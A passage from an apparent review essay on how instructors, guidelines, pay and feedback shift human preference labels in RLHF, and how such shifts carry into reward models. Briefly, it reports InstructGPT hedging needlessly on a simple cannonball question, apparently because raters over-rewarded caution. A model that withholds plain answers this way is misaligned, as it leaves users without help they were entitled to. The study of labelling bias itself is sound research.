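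People seem to make allowances when they judge a violation but not when they describe features. The same problem could arise in a labelling project. Suppose a guideline treats medical advice without a warning as harmful. If raters record only whether the warning is missing, the client will count every such answer as harmful, including one that tells a user to put a plaster on a small cut. If raters judge harm directly, many will let that answer pass. Balagopalan and colleagues found that such a choice can affect a model's performance more than factors developers usually worry about, such as dataset size.

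Nobody in this example is trying to please the client, so removing every hint of its hopes from the guideline wouldn't help.

Researchers can also keep the question the same and tell raters more about the material. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment of this kind on tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. In two widely used datasets, crowdworkers had more often labelled tweets as offensive or abusive when they had features of this dialect. Ordinary words in the dialect can sound rude to people who don't speak it. One commercial tool trained on crowdworkers' labels rated "I saw his ass yesterday" as 95% toxic and "I saw him yesterday" as 6% toxic.

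Sap and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judge 1,351 tweets under three conditions, using different workers for each condition and collecting five judgements per tweet in each. The control group saw no information about dialect. The researchers showed a second group the tweet's likely dialect and instructed them to treat it as a clue to the author's race. They encouraged a third group to consider the author's likely race, based on the dialect. All workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering no (0), maybe (0.5) or yes (1).

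When workers rated whether tweets in African American English were offensive to anyone, the average answer was 0.55 in the control group and 0.44 both among workers told about dialect and among workers told to consider race. The share of plain "yes" answers was 42.5% in the control group, 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group. The control group's average differed from the other two by about 0.25 SD, close to the 0.3 SD that a single strong sentence produced in the experiments of de Quidt and colleagues. Answers about whether the tweets offended the workers themselves differed significantly from the control group only in the race group, where the average was 0.25 compared with 0.33, a difference of about 0.18 SD.

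Sap and colleagues wanted workers to interpret the tweets with more knowledge, and that knowledge probably caused part of the shift. But they also point out that workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and an instruction to think about a Black author's race strongly suggests which answer the researchers would welcome. The shift in reported personal offence could reflect this pressure, although knowing who wrote a word can change how it feels to read it. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.25 SD shift came from information and how much from wanting to give an acceptable answer.

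This problem is likely to recur in guidelines for judging harm. A client that explains why a group's speech is easily misread gives raters information they need, but also shows them which kind of mistake it most wants to avoid. Some raters may then mark abusive messages as harmless. To detect this, the client would have to include abusive messages and check whether raters still identify them.

### Copying the examples and shaping the AI

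Worked examples can influence people in ways the person who chose them never noticed. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined 14 datasets that developers use to test whether AI systems understand language. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions that included a few examples. For each dataset, the researchers identified the most common word pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

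In a dataset called Quoref, about 36% of the examples shown to workers asked for the name of a person or thing in much the same words, and so did nearly 60% of the questions the workers wrote. Across the 14 datasets, the main pattern appeared in about 73% of the examples and 61% of the workers' questions. Giving workers more examples didn't necessarily reduce their use of the pattern, since the five datasets in which it was more common in the workers' questions than in the examples had relatively many examples.

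These figures alone don't prove that workers copied the examples, because a dataset about how long events last will contain many questions that begin with "how long" whatever examples the workers see. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the questions about the length of events used the main pattern, compared with 38% without them. For Quoref, the figures were 32% and 8%. The students also used fewer patterns when they had examples, four instead of ten for one task and five instead of nine for the other.

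This is fairly direct evidence that examples can pass on a feature nobody asked for, although there were few participants and all of them worked on language technology. The students may have thought the researchers wanted questions like the examples, or the examples may just have been what came to mind first. As with the three long answers in the invented guideline, only the first explanation is a demand effect.

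Raters choose between existing answers, so unlike writers, they cannot copy a phrase from an example. A pattern in the examples can affect their labels only if one of the two answers has more of it. Many pairs do differ in length, and many differ in their use of bullet points, apologies or cheerful openings. However, writers have little reason to stick to a pattern once they think of a better question, while raters must choose every time. The experiment with the graduate students therefore makes it more plausible that raters absorb patterns from examples, but the 24- and 30-point differences are a poor guide to how many preference labels would change.

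Raters may also answer differently because they know what their labels are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite two papers by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) as evidence that people often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. Sometimes they override their own judgement to teach the system a norm they want it to have. For example, a rater who enjoys sarcastic answers might choose a polite one because they think an AI that talks to millions of people should be polite.

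A client that wants to know how people think an AI should behave may welcome this influence, but one that wants to know which answers people enjoy will get distorted labels. Projects that ask only which answer is better get a mixture of the two judgements. The influence comes from the task itself, so it would remain even if nobody on the project hinted at a preferred answer. A training call could strengthen it, though, for example if the team lead talks at length about the responsibility of shaping a product used by children.

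### How firmly raters hold their labels

Changing the format of a task can change labels even when the same people judge the same answers. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 students from a graduate computer science course to judge chatbot answers from a public dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. The study used 720 conversations, each with two possible answers. In one task, students rated each answer on its own from 1 to 5. In another, at a different time and in a different order, they saw both answers and chose one or said they had no preference.

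Dsouza and Kovatchev then worked out which answer each student had rated higher and found that it matched the student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Direct choices by two different students matched 59% of the time. Counting matches this way makes the students look more erratic than they were, because "no preference" against a choice of either answer counts as a mismatch. In about 12% of cases, a student rated one answer higher but chose the other. On a measure that corrects for chance agreement, students agreed with themselves somewhat better than with one another (0.50 compared with 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement).

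No student repeated a task in the same format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary changes of mind. Dsouza and Kovatchev found little overlap between the two formats in the items on which two students disagreed strongly, which calls into question whether the same pairs are close calls in every format. Some mismatch is expected with only two students per item, since one careless answer can create a strong disagreement. Still, a pair that looks easy when raters see both answers side by side may be difficult in another format, so a client that redesigns the screen can't assume that a cue will affect the same pairs as before.

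Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable ratings in two existing datasets where people had rated prompts or answers on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot conversations, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated nearly identical material twice. In 136 of them, about 20%, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

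In the other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. Nearly 17% of the time, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help with defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. Three pairs are too few to represent all prompts about harm. A rater might also see a difference in meaning that the researchers missed, but it is hard to imagine one that would justify a gap of 100 points. In a small additional survey, about 13% of participants rated equivalent content inconsistently.

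When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing any sizeable group of raters would change some verdicts, because a few votes decide a close majority. More consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, which is better evidence that the removal pushes labels toward "harmful". Part of that gap may come from the scale itself, since a rater who puts nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

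Screening raters for agreement with the researchers could shift a client's labels. Dismissing erratic raters could too, by making the verdicts on harm stricter. The client couldn't easily predict which raters it would lose for being erratic, because age, politics, personality and similar traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent raters were.

Whether an instructor can easily shift labels as unstable as these depends on why they are unstable. A weak cue can easily change the choice of a rater who sees little difference between two answers, but a rater who clicks at random pays no attention to the cue. Under the rough model of choices between two answers, a cue of 0.2 SD turns an even split into 58–42. If carelessness doubles the random variation in judgements, the same cue produces a split of only 54–46. This is consistent with De Quidt and colleagues' finding that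 attentive people responded more to cues.

The inconsistent ratings of "Hello" are probably closer to random clicking, since few people have a view on the quality of a greeting. The different ratings of equivalent prompts are more worrying, because those raters seem to have responded to the wording. If the wording of the material being rated can shift a judgement by 30 points or more, the wording of a guideline might do the same, though Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test guidelines.

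### Silence about a swapped answer

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides evidence that people hold their preference labels loosely. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific to compare chatbot answers in the usual way. Each person judged 20 pairs and explained about half of their choices on a separate page, which showed one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one." On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the answer the person had rejected.

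Participants objected in 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went unreported. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*, and earlier experimenters had found it when they secretly swapped photographs of faces. In one of Wu's trials, a participant chose an explanation of why people link Lucifer with the planet Venus but, after the swap, defended the rejected answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

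Thirty-nine of the 50 participants reported none of their four swaps, and the other 11 made all 18 objections. The 200 trials are therefore weaker evidence than 200 independent observations would be, but a few careless participants can't explain why so few swaps were reported.

Wu writes that the effect "cannot be attributed to demand characteristics", citing an earlier paper on choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people. The experiment had no condition that would test this, and the claim is doubtful because participants may notice a swap without reporting it.

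Participants read a plain statement from the researchers saying which answer they had chosen, and then had to explain why it was better. The other answer was no longer on the screen, so they couldn't check. Anyone who suspected a mistake could type an objection into the box, which happened 18 times, but the instructions were to explain the choice. Participants also needed an approval rate of at least 95% on Prolific, which gave them a reason to avoid causing trouble. They might well have assumed that the statement was right, or decided that any mistake was the researchers' responsibility.

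The explanations partly support this reading. In 69 trials, more than a third of the total, participants didn't object but gave reasons that fitted their original answer. Some may have written from memory without reading the page properly, while others may have noticed the swap and defended their real choice without mentioning it. In the final questionnaire, nine participants who had never objected during the task described the manipulation, though they could have worked it out only in hindsight, particularly if the questionnaire made them think about it. Wu also mentions recent research on pupil size suggesting that some people who don't report a swap have detected it at some level.

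In 42 trials, however, participants gave reasons that fitted only the swapped answer, which suggests that they had read and believed it, at least for a moment. The remaining 71 explanations were too vague to link to either answer. When participants did not report a swap, their explanations were about as long, and took about as long to write, as explanations of real choices, whereas people who noticed a mistake and were deciding whether to mention it might have hesitated. But even a detailed defence of the swapped answer could come from someone who was just doing what the page required.

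Wu acknowledges as a limitation that participants may have felt a "demand to produce a response", but argues that it makes no practical difference whether a rater misses an error or notices it and says nothing, because a project that records only the final label gets the same label either way. That is true if something has corrupted the label. In this experiment, however, participants had made their choices before the swap, so the swap showed only how they would respond to a false statement about those choices.

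Whether participants noticed the swap matters a great deal for instructor cues. If they didn't, the experiment shows that people often have no firm memory of which chatbot answer they preferred or why. If they noticed and said nothing, it shows people deferring to an instructor's written statement about their own opinion, which is close to a demand effect. A project could address the first problem by keeping both answers on the screen and asking for reasons while raters are choosing, but the second would require making it easy and safe to object. An "I didn't choose this" button on the same page would help to tell the two apart, because people who noticed could say so without interrupting the task.

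A similar situation arises in ordinary labelling when a team lead reviews a disputed item with a rater and misremembers what the rater chose. Wu cites experiments in which people whose choices between faces had been swapped changed their later choices to match the swap. If the same happens with chatbot answers, the team lead's mistake could affect the rater's future labels as well as the conversation. Wu didn't have participants judge the same pairs again, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

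### Who trained the raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Sap and colleagues, Parmar and colleagues, Dsouza and Kovatchev, and Wu all changed what people saw or how they were asked to answer. None randomly assigned people to instructors who differed in tone, presence or stated hopes. Their results therefore can't replace the photo-rating experiments as evidence about an instructor's manner, or the demand treatments as evidence about openly stated wishes.

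Dsouza and Kovatchev's project shows how easily an instructor's influence could go unnoticed. One of the two researchers explained the task to the students, who then had an hour of interactive training. The researchers kept the written instructions vague to encourage personal interpretations, asking for ratings of "quality" without defining it. The training examples covered helpfulness, harmlessness and made-up facts. Students had little guidance on what quality meant beyond those examples and how the instructor talked about them.

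The instructor may not have biased anyone, but if they had shown a preference for detailed answers, many of the 33 students could have picked it up. The usual check on data quality would have missed this, because raters who share a preference agree more often, which makes the labels look better.

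## What documents and fieldwork show about working raters

Commercial developers seldom describe their rater training as openly as Dsouza and Kovatchev did. The fullest accounts, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cover four projects published between 2019 and 2022. The accounts are dated, but the projects treated raters so differently that the resulting labels are worth comparing.

### From a software interface to video calls

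In 2019 OpenAI's researchers had almost no direct contact with the people who labelled for them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes how they sent texts through a software interface to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and got choices back. For each item, the rater picked the best of four options. The written instructions for judging summaries of Reddit posts were a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also sent Scale about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

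The trained models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters still preferred the model's summary to one written by a person for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. They even preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues hadn't wanted raters to favour copying. They had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had said nothing against copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate. They add that it is very easy to check whether a summary is copied, so raters who relied mainly on that check could work quickly. If this explanation is right, the raters found a shortcut in a vague task, without any hint that copying was welcome. Keeping researchers and raters apart therefore didn't prevent distorted labels,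 and the researchers didn't notice the problem while they were collecting the data.

OpenAI's next summarisation project went to the other extreme, with the chat room, office hours and video calls described earlier. Stiennon and colleagues counted a summary as good if they judged it good, and hired raters because they didn't have time to make all the comparisons themselves. Their guideline listed qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, but gave no fixed rules for weighing one against another. Instead it told raters, "This is something you'll pick up through practice and feedback on our website." The researchers therefore wanted raters to learn part of the specification from researchers' feedback. A rater can't easily tell whether feedback on a disputed pair reflects a considered standard or a researcher's passing taste.

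The group was small for the amount of data it produced. The acknowledgements name 36 contractors, and the published dataset contains nearly 65,000 comparisons.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues kept the close contact with raters and kept the team small, because it is easier to communicate intensively with a few people who do the task full time. The instructions changed during the project. Early on, raters had to say whether an output was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the output. The same raters did the training labels and the final evaluations, though the two tasks had different priorities. After months of putting helpfulness first, raters may have carried some of that habit into the evaluations, or may have concluded from the new priorities what the company had cared about all along.

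Anthropic tried to give its crowdworkers less instruction, largely letting them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that they hoped varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. Workers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

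Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading samples of their conversations, assuming that people who wrote well and raised interesting topics would also judge replies well. They didn't select for agreement with the researchers. They used the project's Slack channel and email mainly to make sure the pay was fair and to hear about problems. When workers pointed out that one type of model responded slowly, the researchers raised the pay for working with it.

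A small group did most of the work, however. When the researchers looked for their most prolific workers, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. If that share had held for the whole dataset of some 162,000 comparisons, these workers would have made about 6,500 choices each, on average. A preference that a few of them shared, wherever it came from, could have affected a good part of the dataset.

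### Agreement with and without close contact

All four papers report how often people made the same choice, but the figures need adjusting before anyone can compare them. Someone who picks at random from two options matches another person half the time, and someone who picks from four matches a quarter of the time. The usual correction subtracts the chance rate from the observed rate and divides by the largest possible improvement on chance:

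$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Random choice then scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1.

| Project | Raters | How the project selected them | Observed agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Freelancers working for Scale AI | Gold questions | 38–46% between raters and researchers, four options | 0.17–0.28 |
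| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | At least 36 | Speed and agreement with researchers | 77% between raters and researchers | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | About 40 | Agreement with researchers and handling of sensitive content | 73% between raters | 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | About 20 produced most of the data | Quality of their conversations | 63% between raters and researchers | 0.26 |

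The top row gives a range because the paper by Ziegler and colleagues contradicts itself. The main text gives the agreement between researchers and raters as 38% on how positive a story continuation was and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix gives 44% and 38% instead, and lists 38% and 46% as the agreement between raters. The corrected value is low with either set of figures.

Raters and researchers agreed at about 0.2 to 0.3 in the two projects with light contact and at more than 0.5 in the project with close contact. In both the 2019 and 2020 projects, researchers agreed with one another at about 0.5. Close contact seems to have raised agreement between raters and researchers to at least the level of agreement among researchers.

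The comparison is rough because the projects also differed in their tasks and in the difficulty of their pairs, which alone has a large effect on agreement. In the 2020 project, agreement between raters and researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Stiennon and colleagues also dismissed their weakest performers, which raises agreement even if no individual rater improves. Their main figure of 77% comes from one type of pair for which they had many researcher labels, and they estimate 73% for the whole training set.

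### Why agreement can't separate skill from imitation

Suppose 60% of a project's pairs are easy, and raters match the researchers on 90% of those. The other 40% are close calls, on which they match half the time. Overall agreement, the project's main quality measure, is 74%. Now suppose the researchers unknowingly favor long answers, picking the longer one in 80% of close calls, and raters who study the feedback start doing the same. They now match the researchers on 68% of close calls (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and overall agreement rises to 81%. These numbers are invented, but the result is general. Agreement has improved only because raters have adopted the researchers' preference for long answers.

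The same rise would follow if raters had learned to spot factual errors they used to miss. Telling the two explanations apart would require looking at which labels changed.

Agreement among researchers has the same weakness. Stiennon and colleagues report that they agreed with one another on 65% to 80% of comparisons, depending on difficulty, but on about 95% after discussing them. In some discussions, one researcher presumably pointed out something the other had overlooked, but in others, one may have deferred to a more confident colleague. Raters who discuss disputed pairs with a researcher on a video call have more reason to defer, because the researcher can fire them.

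One result seems to count against the idea that close contact makes raters alike. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors. This group took no screening test and produced no training data, and its members agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters who had made the training data. If selection and months of contact had given the screened raters strongly shared tastes, they should have agreed more than the second group did. But agreement depends heavily on how close the paired responses are, so the gap may only mean that the second group had easier pairs.

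The researchers also divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small gap is good evidence that the models hadn't merely learned individual quirks. But all five groups had the same researchers, guidelines and chat room, so any taste the raters had picked up from the researchers would have raised accuracy in both tests and looked like successful generalisation.

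Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers described their 63% agreement with crowdworkers as poor. Yet on a sample of about 320 comparisons, their largest reward model, trained on the crowdworkers' labels, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. Much of the disagreement was probably individual inconsistency, which partly averages out in training. If the crowdworkers had shared a standard that conflicted with the researchers', the model should have learned it.

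Whether 63% is a bad result also depends on the raters' role. In Coyne's terms, checking labels against the designers' own answers makes sense if raters extend the designers' judgement. Checking raters against one another suits that role too, as well as questions of fact. Neither check makes sense if raters are there to represent the range of views in a population, since representatives of a divided public ought to disagree. Researchers who invite crowdworkers to use their own idea of harm, and then worry that the crowdworkers don't share theirs, have mixed two of these roles.

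Hints could accumulate over months, so it matters whether raters' preferences drift as they gain experience. Stiennon and colleagues worried about this and included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one unchanging model in most of their batches. The share of raters preferring one kind to the other stayed about the same throughout the project. This is some evidence against drift, but only in preferences for features on which the two kinds of summary differed. If raters had grown fonder of a feature equally common in both, the share would not have changed.

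### How raters get paid for matching the client

In the 2019 project, Scale AI controlled freelancers' work mainly through gold questions. According to Ziegler and colleagues, Scale first used the written description to teach the task to a few trusted raters. These raters labelled a large set of items, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed. It then mixed these gold questions into the freelancers' ordinary work, used the answers to estimate each freelancer's reliability, and stopped using those who did badly. It adjusted the proportion of gold questions as it went, partly according to its confidence in each freelancer.

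The answer key therefore recorded how a few trusted raters had understood the client. Scale sometimes also compared results with a small number of labels from the researchers. If the trusted raters had read too much into the client's examples, freelancers would have had to make the same mistake to keep their work. The client would have had trouble discovering this, because Scale didn't show its customers the details of the process.

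Gold questions chosen in this way are also easier than average, because items that divided the trusted raters were left out. A freelancer could pass by getting the clear cases right, however they labeled the close calls. This weakens the incentive to guess the client's taste on close calls, where raters are easiest to influence. Passing the test is also weak evidence about the labels on those pairs.

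The gold questions all came from the original model, whose writing became easier to tell apart from that of the model in training as training went on. The prediction that a bonus for agreement acts like a wish to please assumed that raters can't recognise the gold questions. Freelancers who could recognise them had an incentive to match the answer key on those questions only.

OpenAI changed the arrangement in 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they completed. This removed the reward for rushing. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare raters, and the researchers occasionally labelled items themselves. These checks mattered because the project dismissed its lowest performers.

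Even without a bonus, such a check can give raters a strong reason to learn what the researchers like. The hypothetical raters agreed with the researchers 74% of the time before they picked up the preference for length and 81% afterwards. If the project checks 40 comparisons and reconsiders anyone who scores below 75%, a rater has a 47% chance of falling short at the lower rate and a 12% chance at the higher one. An hourly employee who adopts the researchers' unnoticed preference therefore cuts the risk by about three quarters without getting any better at the job.

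Projects may not gain much by removing raters who disagree. When Stiennon and colleagues left out the labels of workers with lower agreement rates, their reward models did not become more accurate, and most of their attempts to filter the data reduced accuracy. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than discarding them.

Anthropic's crowdworkers faced different incentives. Bai and colleagues banned a small number of people for very low-quality data but didn't remove anyone for choosing differently from the researchers. Workers who wanted to be kept on had more to gain from writing sophisticated conversations than from guessing which reply a researcher would prefer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who supplied about 80% of the data, were paid piece rates and produced labels much faster than those on Upwork, a freelancing site where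 clients can easily pay by the hour. The researchers found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork.

Clients on Mechanical Turk can reject a piece of work. The worker then isn't paid for it, and their approval rating, which other clients use to screen workers, falls. A worker who doesn't know what leads to rejection has a reason to play safe, for example by choosing whichever answer looks more like the ones in the instructions.

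The consequences of disagreement differed widely across these arrangements. A freelancer at Scale risked removal for disagreeing on clear cases, a contractor on the 2020 project risked it on disputed cases as well, and a crowdworker at Anthropic risked little. If pay and job security drive demand effects among raters, the effects should have been strongest on the 2020 project. Its researchers also had the most opportunities to correct a rater's mistaken guess about what they wanted.

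### What guidelines asked for and what raters chose

Written guidelines show what a client wanted, but raters don't always follow them. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both honest and helpful. Yet Bai and colleagues found that workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which they could have discovered by clicking on them. The researchers hadn't expected workers to do much fact-checking, and workers on piece rates may have guessed this. If so, they correctly judged how seriously the client meant the written rule, even though they misapplied it.

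InstructGPT's raters may have applied an instruction too broadly. Ouyang and colleagues asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, because it depended on factors such as the size of the cannonball and the distance to the pumpkin. The researchers suspect that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward answers that admit uncertainty. Raters would then have favoured cautious answers in general, and the reward model would have learned the same preference.

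If that is what happened, it is a good candidate for a demand effect in a real project. The researchers wanted the model to admit uncertainty when there was some, and raters may have come to believe that the client liked hedging for its own sake. But the suspicion is based on the model's behaviour, and the hedging could have come from another stage. To find out, the researchers would have needed labels from a second group of raters who had never seen the instruction.

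An accident in the 2019 project shows that raters can also follow a rule exactly and still help produce the opposite of what the client wants. In the task that asked for positive story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues had told raters never to choose sexually explicit text, even if its tone was happy. A programming error then reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce the text raters liked least. It soon wrote only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that any rater should be able to stop a training run if it is going wrong, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can stop the line by pulling a cord.

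The people labelling that night could see that something was wrong, but they had no direct way to tell anyone at OpenAI. This is a drawback of keeping raters at a distance. A chat room exposes raters to the researchers' tastes, but it also lets them report a broken model, a confusing rule or a gold question with the wrong answer.

Written principles also leave a lot undecided, even for careful raters. Ziegler and colleagues describe raters having to choose among four summaries that each had some defect, such as an inaccuracy or a missing point. The instructions listed accuracy and coverage of the important points but didn't specify how to weigh one against the other. Honest raters, including the researchers, found it difficult to be consistent. A remark about what the client cares about most is especially useful to a rater in this position, whether or not the client meant it as a rule.

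### How much outsiders can find out

Little of this detail is available for recent systems. In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) read OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, focusing on how the company selects and instructs raters. (A system card is a document a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and risks.) They conclude that current disclosure is too limited for people with different values to evaluate the finished systems meaningfully.

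On one account, RLHF combines survey research and content moderation. Developers collect, filter and combine people's judgements, as in a survey, and the result determines which outputs a system may produce, as in content moderation. On this view, the common description of RLHF as learning human preferences is misleading, because developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out disagreements or merge them into a single answer.

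D'Alonzo and colleagues find current practice weak in several respects by the standards of survey research. One is construct validity, or whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure. The 2019 labels that favoured copied summaries failed on this count, because the researchers wanted to know which summary was best, but many raters seem to have chosen the one that was quickest to verify. Another is the definition of the population. A survey organisation says whose opinions its sample represents, whereas "human preferences" could mean those of the public, the users or 40 contractors.

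D'Alonzo and colleagues rely on one company's public documents, which show what the company chose to disclose but can't show what a team lead emphasised on a call. Even a complete guideline may not be enough to predict what raters will prefer. Someone who had read the 2019 instructions for Reddit summaries would have expected raters to reward accurate statements of the important points, and hardly anyone would have predicted that they would prefer the first three sentences of a post to a summary written by a person. Only the labels made that preference clear, so an outsider needs both the instructions and the labels to learn how the instructions affected a dataset.

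### Laboratory participants, online participants and raters

These developers' accounts show that instructors had many opportunities to influence labels unintentionally, and that raters often had a motive to go along with what they thought the instructors wanted. The accounts don't measure how far the labels moved as a result, and none of the developers reports giving a hint to only a random subset of raters.

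Estimates of the effect's size therefore have to come from experiments on people in rather different circumstances. The table below describes typical cases, and every column has exceptions.

| | Laboratory participants | Online participants | Working raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with the instructor | In person, for one session | Written text, sometimes a recording | From none, through a vendor's interface, to chat rooms and video calls |
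| Pay | A small sum or course credit; in economic experiments, partly according to their choices | A small sum, sometimes with a bonus of cents or a few dollars | Hourly wages or piece rates, sometimes for full-time work |
| Repetition | Minutes to an hour of similar judgements | A few decisions | Up to thousands of comparisons over weeks or months |
| Feedback on answers | Usually none | Usually none | Ranges from none to agreement rates and discussion of disputed items |
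| Penalty for disagreeing with the instructor | None | Usually none, apart from experiments that pay for confirming answers | From almost none to removal or dismissal |
| Knowledge of the purpose | Usually hidden, so participants guess | Hidden, or stated as part of the experiment | The client states its criteria; raters guess how to weigh them and what the client likes beyond them |

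## How a shift in labels reaches the reward model

Suppose, for illustration, that a cue shifts working raters' judgements of chatbot answers as much as written cues shifted people's choices in games and surveys. The raters' screening, pay and months of feedback could make the actual shift larger or smaller.

### From SD units to labels to scores

A client might have no view on caution but include a phrase in its guideline that suggests it likes cautious answers. If the phrase moves raters' leanings 0.13 SD towards the more cautious of two equally good answers, then under the rough model of choices between two answers, raters would choose the cautious one 55.2% of the time instead of 50%.

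A reward model that fits this share exactly has to give the cautious answer a higher score. Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the difference between the two scores gives

$$\Delta r = \ln\frac{0.552}{1-0.552} \approx 0.21$$

Other effect sizes from the experiments on written cues convert in the same way.

| Shift in judgement | Where the figure comes from | Cautious answer wins | Score advantage |
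|---|---|---|---|
| 0.065 SD | One weakly worded sentence, roughly | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 0.13 SD | The gap between two weak sentences pushing in opposite directions | 55.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.21 SD | The average of 52 studies with deliberate cues | 58.3% | 0.34 |

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) apply the same conversion to a different cause. They propose that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour emotionally validating answers. Using numbers that are also illustrative, they calculate that raising those answers' win rate from 50% to 53% would add about 0.12 to the score difference. In their model, if only a fraction of the labels are affected, the overall shift is proportionally smaller. If 40% of the labels came from raters who had read the phrase about caution, the cautious answer would win 52.1% of the time and have a score advantage of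 about 0.08.

The reward model applies this advantage to answers that no rater has seen. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describe a simple reward model as a weighted sum of features of the prompt and the response. Fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the features of the two responses being compared. If caution is one of the features, and nothing else distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones, the fit accounts for the shift in labels by changing the weight on caution. Pairs in which both answers are equally cautious do not affect that weight.

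Easy pairs can also affect the reward model. If 90% of raters would have chosen the bolder answer, a 0.13 SD shift in judgement lowers the share to 87.5%. Few labels change, but the fitted score gap shrinks by 0.25, slightly more than it changes on a tied pair. This assumes the cue moves judgement equally on both kinds of pair, which is doubtful when one answer contains an obvious error.

Raters who would otherwise be evenly split still choose the bolder answer 45% of the time after reading the phrase. The reward model gives each answer a fixed score, so it ranks the cautious answer first in every pair that would otherwise have tied, and in every pair where the bolder answer would have led by less than 0.21. If score differences between paired answers are normally distributed with a mean of zero and an SD of 1, the top-ranked answer changes in about 8% of pairs.

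### Why more labels don't remove the shift

With 20,000 labels on evenly matched pairs, the sampling error of the cautious answer's share is about 0.35 percentage points, and the 5.2-point shift is nearly 15 times as large. With 200,000 labels, the error falls to 0.11 points, but the estimate stays near 55.2% instead of moving toward 50%.

These errors are correct only if every label is independent, but one rater's labels tend to resemble each other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard correction called the design effect, which multiplies the variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where *n* is the size of a cluster, such as the labels from one rater, and ρ is the correlation within it. If 40 raters supply 500 labels each and ρ is 0.01, the sampling error rises from 0.35 to about 0.87 points. If ρ is 0.1, it reaches 2.5 points, and the shift is only about twice the error. Correlation makes the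 shift harder to measure but, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out for their own case, does not change its expected size.

Misclicks and lapses of attention have a different effect. Suppose raters press the wrong button on 10% of pairs, regardless of what the answers contain. A tied pair stays at 50%, but a pair that raters would have split 73–27 ends up at about 68–32, and the gap in learned reward shrinks from 1 to 0.78. Collecting more labels won't restore the lost 0.22, but the better answer still gets the higher reward, and the errors don't favor cautious or bold answers.

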